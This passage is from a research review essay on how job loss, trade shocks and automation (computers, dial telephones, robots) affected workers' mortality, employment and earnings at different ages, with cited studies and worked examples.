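The Dutch evidence does not fit that prediction. In *Job Loss, Firm-Level Heterogeneity and Mortality*, Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2015) studied men aged 45 to 59 who had worked for the same firm for at least five years. Those whose firms closed suddenly between 2003 and 2005 were 0.60 percentage points (34 percent) more likely to die within five years, or about 24 deaths per 1,000 men instead of 18. Yet displaced men could draw unemployment benefits worth 70 percent of their old wage for up to five years, and many also received severance pay.

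Bloemen and colleagues found almost the same effect below age 52 as above it. Nobody in their Dutch sample was over 59, so this result is consistent with the small effect near retirement in Pennsylvania. It suggests that the risk stays substantial through most of a man's fifties, even where benefits are generous.

Bloemen and colleagues also measured how much unhealthy workforces could distort the result. More workers had died at the closing firms than at surviving firms in the four years before the closures. When they ignored this and other differences between the firms' workforces, the estimated effect rose from 0.60 to 0.83 percentage points. Studies without data on these differences may therefore overstate the effect by a third or more, although the size of the bias will vary by country.

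Bloemen and colleagues review studies of plant closures in Sweden and Denmark, which lack that correction but have similar results. In Sweden, Eliason and Storrie found that men were 44 percent more likely to die within four years. In Denmark, Browning and Heinesen found an increase of 36 percent over the same period. The corresponding Dutch figure is 41 percent. The Danish increase falls to 17 percent over ten years and 10 percent over twenty. Since the 20-year figure includes the larger early increase, the increase in the second decade must have been below 10 percent, which is less than most of the Pennsylvania estimates. Stronger safety nets may limit the long-term harm more than they prevent early deaths.

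Job loss appears to have raised mortality in Finland, as in other countries. Martikainen, Mäki and Jäntti (2007) reported no increase there after workplace closures and downsizing, but later studies with longer records did. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2021) examined plant closures during Finland's depression of the early 1990s, when output fell by 11 percent and unemployment reached 16 percent. So many plants closed that the displaced workers resembled the average worker in earnings and health, which reduces selection bias. For every 10,000 displaced men, there were 14 extra deaths within five years and about 66 within twenty.

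An effect of 14 deaths per 10,000 is less than a quarter of the Dutch figure, and researchers could easily miss it in a small sample or a short follow-up. Another analysis of Finnish registers, *Causally informative analyses of the effect of job displacement*, followed 590,823 private-sector employees aged 25 to 55 until 2020. It also links displacement to higher mortality after adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics. The 2007 result is therefore weak evidence that the Finnish welfare system prevents all of these deaths, though it may well prevent some.

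*Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2024) found that mass layoffs in Brazil raised men's risk of death by 23 percent and their risk of hospitalization by 33 percent. Women's health did not change. Among men, the effects appeared across all ages, levels of education and lengths of tenure, so it is hard to explain the harm as peculiar to older men or to those who lost a job they had expected to keep for life.

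The evidence on older Americans outside Pennsylvania is mixed. According to Bloemen and colleagues, a survey-based study by Michaud, Crimmins and Hurd found that plant closures had no effect on older workers' mortality, but that other layoffs raised it by 9.4 percent in the long run. Employers chose whom to let go in those layoffs, so workers' poor health beforehand may explain the increase. The survey was too small to estimate the effect on deaths directly, so Michaud and colleagues inferred it from blood tests and other physical measurements.

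### Stress, habits and lost income

The sharp rise in deaths straight after a layoff suggests that stress is a cause, because it comes too soon to result from years of lower pay. In the Netherlands, the risk of dying within a year rose by 86 percent, and strokes and related diseases accounted for much of the increase over five years. Deaths from suicide and alcohol rose in both the Swedish and Danish studies, and deaths from circulatory disease also rose in the Danish one.

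Smoking may contribute too. A Norwegian study by Black, Devereux and Salvanes found that displaced men and women, mostly in their early forties, were more likely to smoke every day and had worse cardiovascular health seven years later. Bloemen and colleagues also report more deaths from smoking-related cancers, which they attribute to changed habits. But lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, so a man who dies of it within five years of a layoff was probably a heavy smoker long before. Their adjustments may not have fully removed earlier differences in health between displaced workers and the comparison group.

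Lost income better explains the later deaths. In the Pennsylvania data, men whose earnings were 10 percent lower had a death rate about 5 percent higher. Displacement cut long-run earnings by 15 to 20 percent, which on that basis would raise the death rate by 7.5 to 10 percent. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower earnings could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run effect. Less predictable earnings could add about 3 percentage points to the increase in the death rate.

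These calculations treat low earnings as a cause of poor health, but poor health often causes low earnings. A man who becomes depressed after a layoff may earn less and die earlier because of the depression rather than the lower pay. Sullivan and von Wachter therefore also compared groups of workers whose losses were predictable from characteristics such as their industry or the size of their employer. Groups with larger earnings losses still had larger increases in mortality, but in most versions of the analysis the link was 40 to 50 percent weaker than for individuals. In Finland, Gathmann and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the extra deaths among displaced men to lost family income.

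A Dutch comparison also suggests that financial loss does not explain the deaths that follow job loss. Workers whose firms went bankrupt rarely received severance pay, so if money were the cause, their mortality should have risen more than that of workers at firms that closed in other ways. Bloemen and colleagues found no effect on mortality when they looked at bankruptcies alone. But only 232 displaced men died in their whole sample, and the bankruptcy analysis used only some of those deaths, so it may have missed an effect.

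### Effects on husbands, wives and children

Unusually, the Finnish study also followed displaced workers' partners, married or unmarried. Twenty years after the closures, there had been 110 extra deaths for every 10,000 displaced men, about 40 percent of them among the men's partners. Studies that count only workers would miss the partners' deaths.

When a woman lost her job, neither she nor her partner became more likely to die. The women in Gathmann and colleagues' sample had similar employment rates and experience to the men, so weaker ties to work probably don't explain this. Lost income explains part of the difference between the effects of men's and women's job loss, since family income fell further when the man lost his job. Partners did little to make up the lost income, and ten years later their employment was only 1 percent higher than in comparable couples.

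Gathmann and colleagues found little sign that widowhood explained the partners' deaths either. Both displaced men and their partners had more mental health problems. Displaced men who had been the main breadwinner suffered less harm to their health than other displaced men, which is the opposite of what one would expect if losing that role were the main source of distress. In Brazil, Amorim and colleagues found that men's job loss also harmed their children's health.

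### Deaths in places hit by trade

A factory closure can harm people who never worked there, and studies of whole areas can detect that harm. In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) examined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed US tariffs on Mexican goods from 1994. They compared local labour markets whose industries faced more Mexican competition with those facing less, adjusting for how much manufacturing each area had. Death rates in the two groups followed similar paths before 1994, then diverged as employment fell in the exposed areas.

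Over the next 15 years, the agreement raised the age-adjusted death rate by 0.68 percent in an area with average exposure. The difference between the most and least exposed quarters of areas was 1.9 percent. This difference was 8.9 percent for men who were 25 to 44 in 1994, but 0.9 percent for men of 65 and over. The younger men also had the largest falls in employment.

The pattern is different when measured in deaths instead of percentages. People aged 65 and over accounted for about half of the extra deaths, and men aged 25 to 64 for about a third. Three-quarters of the older people who died were women, most of them widows. Few of them can have lost jobs themselves. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that some had depended on money from children or grandchildren who were now out of work, and survey data show that widows receive more such help than married women. This is only suggestive,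 but it means that even a complete record of what happened to displaced workers would leave out many of the deaths.

Competition from China also raised mortality. Finkelstein and colleagues cite Pierce and Schott, who linked it to more fatal drug overdoses among working-age people, and Autor and colleagues, who found higher mortality among young men relative to young women. NAFTA increased deaths from nearly every major cause, and overdoses and suicides were a small share of the extra deaths.

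### Why deaths can fall in a recession

In a well-known 2000 study, Ruhm found that when unemployment rises in an American state, its death rate tends to fall, which is surprising if losing a job is so dangerous. Traffic deaths drop especially sharply, and deaths from preventable causes such as heart disease also decline. People may drive less, and those working shorter hours may have more time to look after themselves.

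Both findings can be true, because few people lose a long-held job even in a bad recession. Suppose 1 worker in 100 is displaced and becomes twice as likely to die that year, while everyone else becomes 2 percent less likely to die. The overall death rate then falls by about 1 percent. Sullivan and von Wachter add that Ruhm measured deaths during the downturn itself, whereas most of the deaths they link to displacement came years later. The typical worker in a recession also loses little lifetime income, while the displaced men in Pennsylvania lost a great deal and were soon working as much as before.

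The Dutch results offer slight evidence of the protective effect. Displaced men in the Netherlands were less likely than others to die from accidents and other external causes apart from suicide, perhaps because they no longer commuted. But in Denmark displaced men were more likely to die in traffic accidents, so less commuting can't be the only way job loss affects accidental deaths.

This argument explains why recessions can reduce deaths overall, but not why trade shocks increase them. Finkelstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of jobs lost. When the share of an area's adults who have jobs falls by one percentage point, the death rate rises by about 1.5 percent if trade caused the fall, but drops by about 0.5 percent if a recession did. About 80 percent of the jobs lost to NAFTA were in manufacturing, a much larger share than in a typical recession. In the Great Recession,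 too, deaths rose with local losses of manufacturing jobs and fell with losses of other jobs.

The reason is still uncertain, and the pattern applies to areas, not to the people who lose their jobs. About four-fifths of the displaced men in Pennsylvania came from manufacturing, but Sullivan and von Wachter found that the long-run effect on mortality did not differ significantly between these men and those displaced from other industries. If AI mainly displaces office workers, local death rates may not rise as they did after NAFTA, but the workers who lose their jobs could still die earlier than they would have otherwise.

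## Trade shocks and recovery through new generations

An area that loses factory jobs can recover even if its former factory workers do not. The best American evidence comes from Chinese competition, which grew quickly after 2000 and hit some areas much harder than others. By 2019 the harder-hit areas had regained as many jobs as they had lost, and probably more. But the growth came mainly from young adults and immigrants who started work after the shock began.

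### How economists measure the China shock

China's share of the manufactured goods sold in the United States rose from 2.0 percent in 2000 to 7.9 percent in 2007 and then levelled off. Economists call this rise the "China shock". Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, traced its effects to 2019 in American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. They measured each area's exposure by linking its industries to the growth of Chinese imports:

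exposureᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × (ΔMⱼ ÷ Aⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the share of area i's workers who were in industry j in 2000, and ΔMⱼ is the increase in American imports from China in that industry between 2000 and 2007. Aⱼ is total American spending on the industry's goods in 1991. Dividing by it puts large and small industries on the same scale.

Suppose two areas each have 20 percent of their workers in manufacturing, one in furniture and wood products and the other in food. *Trade Adjustment* (2014), by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, reports that the growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 equaled about 15 percent of American spending in furniture and wood products and 0.6 percent in food. Multiplying these figures by 20 percent gives an exposure of 3.0 percentage points for the furniture area and 0.1 for the food area. Autor and colleagues compared areas with the same share of manufacturing, so their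 results reflect which goods an area made, not how industrial it was.

Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which may create jobs at home and hide the harm from competition. To avoid this problem, Autor and colleagues predicted each area's exposure from China's sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. Import growth shared by all these countries probably comes from changes in China, such as better factories, and not from American demand. The method would fail if demand for the same goods had shifted in all the rich countries at once, but in their 2014 study, Autor and colleagues got very similar results with another method that removes such shifts.

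Because the design compares areas with one another, it can't show how many jobs the whole country lost or gained.

### Who filled the new jobs

The estimates are for an area one standard deviation more exposed than average, a large but not extreme difference. By 2010 such an area had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 0.8 percent of its working-age population in 2000, compared with an average area. By 2019 the loss was 1.4 percent, or about 13 percent of the manufacturing jobs in a typical area. Growth in other jobs had offset about 60 percent of the loss by 2010, and it then sped up. In 2019 total employment was higher than in an average area, by 2.1 percent of the initial population.

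The margin of error on that last figure runs from almost nothing to about 4 percent, so the evidence for a full recovery in job numbers is stronger than the evidence for a net gain. The new jobs were mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. About 62 percent of the net growth was in jobs that would have ranked in the bottom third of American earnings in 2000.

Autor and colleagues had employers' records for nearly all private-sector workers in 43 states, so they could break down the change in employment into flows of people. Each number in the table is a percentage of the area's working-age population in 2000. In rows for people leaving, a plus sign means fewer left than in an average area.

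| Flow between 2000 and 2019 | Manufacturing | Other jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000 who were in work by 2019 | −0.75 | +2.43 | +1.68 |
| Adults without a job in 2000 who were in work by 2019 | −0.07 | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Workers arriving from other areas | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.58 |
| Workers leaving for jobs in other areas | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.29 |
| Workers moving from manufacturing to other local jobs | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
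| Workers under 65 leaving employment | −0.04 | −0.38 | −0.42 |
| Workers turning 65 | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| **Total** | **−1.38** | **+3.49** | **+2.11** |

Former factory workers who moved to other local jobs account for only 6 percent of the growth outside manufacturing and 14 percent of the decline within it. More than half of that decline occurred because fewer people who had been children in 2000 started factory jobs. Workers leaving or losing their jobs mattered more in the first few years, when factory workers who left employment altogether accounted for about a third of the decline.

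Immigrants account for the whole increase in adults entering work and more than half of the increase in young entrants. But more immigrants than usual stopped working, turned 65 or moved to other areas. Net of these exits, employment rose by 0.8 points among immigrants and 1.4 points among people born in the United States.

Workers in areas exposed to trade shocks became less likely to take jobs elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave areas that lost jobs. The estimate is imprecise outside manufacturing. Workers may have lacked the money to move or wanted to stay near family. Cheaper housing may also have kept them there, or the places they would have moved to may have been losing factories as well. Autor and colleagues couldn't tell which of these mattered most.

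Because the population also grew, the share of working-age adults with a job did not recover in the same way. For example, if an area with 1,000 working-age adults and 750 jobs gains 42 adults and 21 jobs, its employment rate falls from 75 to 74 percent. In the exposed areas, the rate was 1.4 percentage points lower in 2010 and 1.0 percentage point lower in 2019, though the 2019 gap is not statistically significant.

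Some of the population growth may have had other causes. The estimated effect on the working-age population falls from 5 to 3 percent once Autor and colleagues account for how fast each age group grew between 1970 and 1990. However, exposed areas did not have unusually many children in 2000, and the surge of young workers began about ten years after the shock. Both facts make it less likely that the new generation would have arrived in the same numbers without the shock.

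### What happened to the factory workers

Autor and colleagues also followed people who already worked in manufacturing in 2000. In 2019, those from more exposed areas were 1.2 percentage points less likely to work in local manufacturing, 1.6 points less likely to work in another area, and 2.5 points more likely to have a local job outside manufacturing. Their employment rate had been about 1 point lower in 2010, but by 2019 the gap was 0.3 points and no longer statistically significant.

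Their pay recovered less well. Incumbents who started in the bottom third of earnings were 1.6 percentage points less likely to have reached the top third by 2019, and those who started in the middle third were 1.9 percentage points less likely. Most of the middle group's shortfall was among people still in manufacturing in the same area, so keeping a factory job did not protect their pay growth. Incumbents who started in the top third had almost no lasting loss.

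The recovery in incumbents' employment may look better than it was. Autor and colleagues removed people from the sample when they turned 65, to avoid confusing job loss with retirement. Everyone over 45 in 2000 had therefore left the sample by 2019, including many of the older mid-career workers who might have struggled most to find new jobs. Those aged 46 to 54 in 2000 were still in the sample in 2010, so part of the improvement after that year may come from removing them. Reporting incumbents' results separately by age in 2000 would help show how much.

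### Losses by pay, tenure and age

The 2014 study does compare incumbent workers by age. Autor and colleagues used Social Security records to follow about 508,000 Americans from 1992 to 2007, all of whom had earned at least as much as a full-time minimum-wage job pays in each of the four years before 1992. They measured each person's exposure to import growth by the industry they worked in at the start, and compared manufacturing workers in an industry at the 75th percentile of import growth with similar workers in one at the 25th.

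Over 16 years, the more exposed workers earned less than the less exposed by 46 percent of one year's initial pay, or about 2.5 percent of what the average manufacturing worker earned over the period. Most of the gap came from lower earnings in the years they worked, since they spent only about two weeks longer without any earnings. Later import growth did not predict the earnings of people who had worked in the same industries between 1976 and 1991, which makes it unlikely that these industries were simply in long-term decline.

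The table applies the same comparison to the study's estimates for each group.

| Group | Loss over 16 years, in years of initial pay |
|---|---|
| Lowest-paid third of their age group | 1.22 |
| Middle third | 0.66 |
| Highest-paid third | 0.01 |
| Less than five years' tenure | 1.01 |
| Five years' tenure or more | 0.12 |
| Aged 22–35 in 1992 | 0.58 |
| Aged 36–49 in 1992 | 0.38 |

Pay and tenure matter far more than age in this study. The difference between the two age groups is not statistically significant, and it could easily disappear if losses were measured against expected earnings instead of initial pay. The study also leaves out everyone over 49 in 1992, so it doesn't cover workers who were near retirement when competition began to grow.

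The tenure result is compatible with studies of displaced workers in which long-serving workers lose most, because those studies include only people who lost their jobs, while this one includes everyone in an exposed industry. Long-serving workers may lose more if they are laid off but less on average, because employers lay off newer staff first. They lost about a third as much in earnings from their original employer as newer workers did, and made up nearly two-thirds of that loss in jobs outside manufacturing.

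The jobs workers moved to also explain why losses differed by pay. All three pay groups lost similar amounts at their original employer. The highest-paid third made up nearly all of that loss elsewhere, mostly outside manufacturing. The lowest-paid third tended to move to other factories, where they often faced Chinese competition again, and their total loss grew to about twice what they had lost at their original employer.

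### Whether youth explains who gained

The recovery of exposed areas seems to have favoured older people, even though so many of the new workers were children in 2000. By 2019, employment was 1.7 points higher among people aged 40 to 64 but only 0.4 points higher among those aged 18 to 39. Each group had lost about 0.7 points in manufacturing.

The two results are consistent because the groups contain different people at each date. Someone who was 50 in 2019 was 31 when the shock began. Adults who entered work after 2000 were at least 37 by 2019, so most of them count as older workers. The figure for ages 40 to 64 therefore mixes long-serving locals with immigrants who arrived after the factories had started to close, so it does not show that older factory workers recovered.

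Young people's fortunes also varied too much for youth alone to be the explanation.

| People under 18 in 2000 | Effect on their employment in exposed areas by 2019 |
|---|---|
| With a college degree | +2.49 |
| Without a college degree | −0.80 |
| White | −1.84 |
| Black | +0.41 |
| Hispanic | +2.14 |
| Other ethnic groups | +0.98 |

In exposed areas, young people without degrees were less likely to be working than their counterparts in average areas, and they accounted for the entire fall in factory hiring. Education and the kind of work on offer therefore seem to matter at least as much as age. But Autor and colleagues did not compare entrants and incumbents with the same education in the same kind of job, so their results can't separate these influences.

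Autor and colleagues also couldn't see where people had lived before they started work, and they did not link young workers to their parents. Some of the young workers may be the children of laid-off factory workers, and others may have moved in from elsewhere after college. If most moved in, the recovery is weak evidence about the prospects of the area's own children.

### What an employment rate can hide

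Suppose 750 of an area's 1,000 working-age adults have jobs, and 100 of them work in a factory that closes. Seventy find lower-paid work nearby and 30 never work again. If 120 newcomers then arrive and all find jobs, the employment rate returns to 75 percent, although none of the 100 factory workers has recovered.

Following the same people over time avoids this mistake, but tracking only whether they have a job can still hide a loss of pay. To see whether displaced workers have recovered, researchers also need to track their earnings, group the workers by their age when the shock hit, and keep them in the records after they leave the area or stop working.

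## How computers and robots affected workers at different ages

Employers can shrink an occupation by hiring fewer people (the hiring channel), or by dismissing staff and encouraging them to leave (the separation channel). Hiring cuts mostly hurt people trying to enter the occupation, while separations hurt those already in it. Computers, automatic telephone exchanges and industrial robots all took over tasks that people used to do, but they harmed different age groups, partly because employers used different channels.

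### Why shrinking occupations get old

Suppose 1,000 people work in an occupation and their average age is 42. Each year 100 of them leave, at an average age of 45, and employers hire 100 replacements with an average age of 35. The number of workers and their average age then stay the same. If employers instead hire only 50 replacements, the occupation has 950 workers a year later, and their average age is about 42.4, although nobody has lost a job.

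Autor and Dorn (2009) tested this idea on American occupations in *This Job Is "Getting Old"*. They found that the average age of workers falls as an occupation grows and rises as it shrinks, because employers usually adjust the size of their workforce by changing how many young people they hire.

A rising average age is therefore a sign that hiring has slowed, but it doesn't mean that older workers are safe. They may be staying because their skills are worth little elsewhere, and if they lost their jobs in a later round of cuts, they would be at an age when new ones are harder to find. The average can also hide harm to existing workers, because it falls when older workers retire early.

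### Steady and sudden change

New technology may be less likely to push older workers into retirement if they could prepare for it. In *Technological Change and the Careers of Older Workers*, Bartel and Sicherman (1990) predicted that workers would retire later if technological change was steady and earlier if it suddenly accelerated.

Industries where technology keeps changing tend to train their workers more, which gives people a reason to stay and benefit from the training. But rapid change also makes skills go out of date sooner, which lowers the return on training and encourages earlier retirement. Bartel and Sicherman (1999) point out in *Technological Change and the Labor Market* that theory alone can't determine which effect is larger. The effect of sudden change is easier to predict. It should encourage earlier retirement, because older workers may not have enough time left to earn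 back the cost of retraining they hadn't planned for.

Suppose each year brings a new technique that costs a machinist $2,000 to learn and adds $500 a year to pay. A machinist who plans to retire at 65 breaks even on the technique that arrives at age 61 and skips the next three, ending up with only $1,500 a year less pay than someone who learned them all. Now suppose ten years' worth of techniques arrive together when the machinist is 62. Learning them would cost $20,000 and add only $15,000 to pay by 65, so the machinist skips them. Pay is then $5,000 a year lower than it would be with the new techniques, which makes retiring early more attractive.

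Bartel and Sicherman tested both predictions with surveys of older American men from 1966 to 1983 and data on technological change in 35 industrial sectors. Men in industries with faster average technological change retired later. An unexpected acceleration in that change led men to retire earlier, especially those aged 65 and over.

The first result may partly reflect the kind of men who chose fast-changing industries. In later research on young workers, Bartel and Sicherman found that such industries paid more mainly because they attracted more able people, who might retire later anyway. This objection is weaker for the second result, because the men couldn't have chosen their industry based on a change they didn't expect. But the retirement study used an industry's productivity growth to measure technological change, and productivity can jump for other reasons, such as a recovery from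 a recession.

### Older workers and the computer

The spread of computers was a sudden change for most people who retired before 2017. They had finished high school before computers mattered much in the job market, and many were already in mid-career when the IBM personal computer arrived.

Friedberg (2003) found in *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers* that people who used computers at work retired later than those who did not. Computer skills may have prolonged careers, but the cause could also run the other way, since someone who plans to retire next year has little reason to learn a new program. Hudomiet and Willis (2021), in *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, describe earlier findings on computer use and work, including Friedberg's, as mixed.

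Hudomiet and Willis did not compare individual users with non-users. They used American surveys from 1984 to 2017 to estimate how far workers aged 50 to 69 lagged behind workers in their forties in the same kind of job. They call this lag the knowledge gap:

knowledge gap = P(useful) × [1 − P(knows | useful)]

Hudomiet and Willis assumed that everyone under 50 who needed a computer at work could use one, so they took the share of workers in their forties who used a computer as the share of jobs that needed one. If 50 percent of workers in their forties used a computer and 40 percent of older workers did, then 80 percent of the older workers who needed a computer could use one. The gap, meaning the share of older workers who needed a computer but couldn't use one, would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

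Age gaps in computer use this large were common in highly skilled occupations in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Programmers had no gap because they all used computers from the start. The gap peaked later in less skilled work and had largely disappeared by the mid-2010s.

To estimate the effect on retirement, Hudomiet and Willis first compared older workers in the same kind of job between years when the gap was larger and years when it was smaller. They then compared older workers with younger ones in the same kind of job and the same year, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both age groups equally. A 10-point gap raised the share of older workers who left the labour force each year by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 8 percent. With an increase of 1.2 points, about 38 of every 100 older workers would leave within five years instead of 34.

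The effect varied considerably between groups.

| Group | Extra exits a year per 100 workers, for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|
| Aged 50–54 | 0.5 |
| Aged 55–59 | 1.4 |
| Aged 60–64 | 1.7 |
| Aged 65–69 | 1.0 |
| Men | 0.7 |
| Women | 1.8 |
| Office and administrative workers | 2.4 |

The effect is smaller after 65, perhaps because people who work that long are unusually attached to their jobs. Bartel and Sicherman found the largest response among men of that age, but they studied an earlier period and a different kind of shock.

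These workers mostly went straight into retirement or other inactivity. The gap had almost no effect on the share who became unemployed, so unemployment figures would have missed most of the harm. The gap also moved some people from full-time to part-time work. Among those who worked all year, a 10-point gap lowered annual earnings by about 2.5 percent in the comparison with younger workers and about 6 percent in the comparison without them.

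Hudomiet and Willis also followed people from their late fifties to age 65 in a separate survey. A 10-point gap was associated with about 0.8 fewer years of work, compared with an average of 7.3 years, although the margin of error is wide. They found no significant effect on depression or on whether people enjoyed their work.

Friedberg's result is compatible with these findings. A 10-point gap means 10 of every 100 older workers needed to use a computer but couldn't. If those 10 account for all the extra exits, their chance of leaving rose by about 12 percentage points a year, from 8 to 20 percent. Computer users would then retire later than non-users, and occupations with many non-users would lose older workers early. The group estimates are better evidence that computers caused some of these exits, because one person's retirement plans have little effect on the gap for a whole group.

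But the comparison with workers in their forties doesn't rule out the possibility that older workers in an occupation stopped learning new skills because they all expected to retire early, for example after a change in pensions. The disappearance of the gap in computer use is also less encouraging than it looks, because Hudomiet and Willis counted only people who still had jobs. The gap therefore narrowed when a non-user retired, as well as when one learned to use a computer.

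The results did not change after accounting for how fast each occupation grew or shrank. Computers therefore harmed older workers even when their occupations were not disappearing, because the work now required skills that younger workers were more likely to have.

### When the telephone exchange went automatic

Computers changed many jobs without eliminating them, whereas the automatic telephone exchange eliminated nearly all the jobs in one occupation, often across a whole city at once. In 1920, telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and most were young, white, American-born women. Their employer, AT&T, was the largest in the United States. Over the next 20 years, AT&T introduced dial telephones in more than half of its network, which let callers make their own connections.

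*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. Larger cities tended to switch sooner because manual exchanges became very complicated as they grew. The timing was also partly chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

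To see what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross followed women who held the job in the 1920 or 1930 census to the census ten years later. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers traced them with family trees from the website FamilySearch. They compared operators' outcomes with those of similar working women in the same neighbourhood, then looked at how that gap differed between cities that had switched and cities that had not.

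| Operator's age at first census | Still a telephone operator | Still working | Typical pay in her occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 points | −4.1 points | −6% |
| 21–25 | −7.4 points | −2.6 points | −6% |
| 26 and over | −13.9 points | −6.6 points | −4% |

The oldest group was the most likely to stop working, though the estimates for younger women's employment are less certain. Among operators who still had a job a decade later, the younger women had moved down in pay at least as far as the older women. The census did not record earnings until 1940, so the last column shows the usual pay for women in each occupation and does not include pay cuts within an occupation. Gulyas and Pytka found a similar pattern in Austria, where age was the best predictor of lost employment but not of lower wages.

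"Older" here means only over 25, so the study is weak evidence about a 52-year-old. Many young women of the time left work when they married. Across the whole study, including the comparison group, 35 percent of the youngest women were still working ten years later, compared with 57 percent of those aged 26 and over. Operators who had stayed past 25 were more likely to have made the job a career, so the larger effect on them may have more to do with tenure than age.

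A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs in other industries. The remaining 27, about a third, had done neither. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after a city switched did better. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent, which removed nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Because operators came and went quickly, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that this may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of the women in some cohorts. Yet the share of young women in work did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, while others took lower-paid jobs, such as restaurant work.

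Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) also report in the working-paper version of *Answering the Call of Automation* that newspapers carried more advertisements for these occupations after a city switched. This suggests that employers found new work for young women who would otherwise have become operators, and that these women did not simply displace other workers. The limited wage data show no sign that pay fell much.

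The recovery depended on local conditions. In cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, and in those hit hard by the Great Depression, the lost operator jobs seem to have outweighed the new ones. The shock was also small compared with the whole labour market. Entrants would have a harder time finding other work if a technology closed off a fifth of their jobs instead of a fiftieth.

### Robots in German factories

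In Germany, robots affected young people more than workers already in factories. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) followed German workers from 1994 to 2014 using social security records. It estimated each county's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry added nationwide for every worker it had in 1994. Autor and colleagues used a similar method for Chinese imports.

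Parts of the car industry added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers. A county with a tenth of its workers in those parts, and no robots in its other industries, would have an exposure of more than 10 robots per 1,000 workers.

In *Adjusting to Robots*, an earlier presentation of the research, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) estimated that each robot removed two manufacturing jobs, but that growth in services fully made up for the loss. In the example county, 10 robots per 1,000 workers would remove 20 manufacturing jobs per 1,000 over 20 years, or about one per 1,000 each year. Employers could usually manage such a slow decline by not replacing people who retired or resigned.

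In Germany, manufacturing employment fell because factories hired fewer young people, while existing workers in areas with more robots became more likely to stay at their original plant. Many moved to new tasks within the plant, often in better-paid occupations with less routine work. Dauth and colleagues link this to retraining within firms and to German laws that make dismissals costly. Manufacturing job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which also suggests that institutions influenced how employers adjusted.

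Dauth and colleagues also followed individual workers, since an area's average pay can change simply because different people work there. Robots had little effect on the average earnings of existing workers. Those who stayed at their plants gained, but those who had to change plants or industries, or leave manufacturing, lost a lot of earnings and did not easily recover them. Some of this difference may exist because employers probably tried hardest to keep their most adaptable workers.

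It is also unclear how much young Germans lost. More of them started work in services, and more went to university instead of taking vocational training. Dauth and colleagues think robots may even have benefited young people in the long run. A fall in factory hiring leaves young people with fewer ways to start work, but their loss depends on what they earn elsewhere, and a graduate in business services may well earn more than a machine operator.

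Robots had worse effects in the United States than in Germany. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that they reduced both employment and wages in American local labour markets. Germany's loss of manufacturing jobs was about half as large, and new service jobs offset it. Factories can therefore automate while keeping most of their existing staff, as they did in Germany, but the German experience is a poor guide to countries where employers can dismiss people more easily.

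### When new technology replaces work and when it changes it

The effect on each age group also depends on whether a technology replaces workers' tasks or gives them new tools to learn. An accounting program that automatically records invoices replaces part of a bookkeeper's work. A new design program can make engineers more productive, but one who has spent 20 years using the old program may lose an advantage over recent graduates.

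Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, distinguished labour-saving from labour-augmenting technology by comparing the text of American patents with descriptions of job tasks. They used the AI model GPT-4 to classify each occupation's tasks as routine or non-routine. They then measured how closely each set of tasks matched breakthrough patents, which differed from earlier patents and influenced later ones. They called a technology labour-saving if it matched an occupation's routine tasks and labour-augmenting if it matched the non-routine ones.

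Kogan and colleagues linked these measures to Social Security earnings records for 1978 to 2016. They compared workers who had similar characteristics and past earnings but whose occupations and industries faced different technologies. They followed these workers even if they changed jobs.

Labour-saving technologies reduced the earnings of workers already in the affected jobs by similar amounts at all ages. The losses were also similar for people with and without degrees, and for those who had earned more or less than others in the same kind of job. This suggests that age predicts little about who suffers when a technology replaces workers' tasks.

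Labour-augmenting technologies increased employment and total pay in the occupations they affected. New entrants earned more, but incumbents earned slightly less on average, and the losses were concentrated among older and higher-paid workers. Kogan and colleagues attribute these losses to skills that are specific to one generation of technology and lose value when the next arrives. Employment in an occupation can therefore grow while its most experienced workers earn less.

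This distinction helps explain the results for computers, which often raised the skills a job required and so put older workers at a disadvantage. It also fits the telephone operators reasonably well, since the automatic exchange harmed incumbents of every age, though in different ways. It fits the German results less well, because robots are mostly labour-saving and yet the average incumbent there lost little. German employers may have kept people whom American employers would have dismissed. But institutions may not fully explain this, since Kogan and colleagues cite European studies by Humlum and by Bessen and colleagues in which automation harmed production workers, especially older ones.

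In the American records, more than half of the average earnings loss from labour-saving technologies came from an increase in what Kogan and colleagues call job destruction, in which a worker changes employer and suffers a large fall in earnings. Because the definition includes the fall in earnings, this doesn't prove that losing the job caused it. Still, the pattern resembles the German one, where the people who left their plants had the largest losses.

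When a technology made an industry more productive, workers in that industry tended to gain if the technology did not affect their own tasks. An industry's average pay can therefore rise while the workers most exposed to the technology lose.

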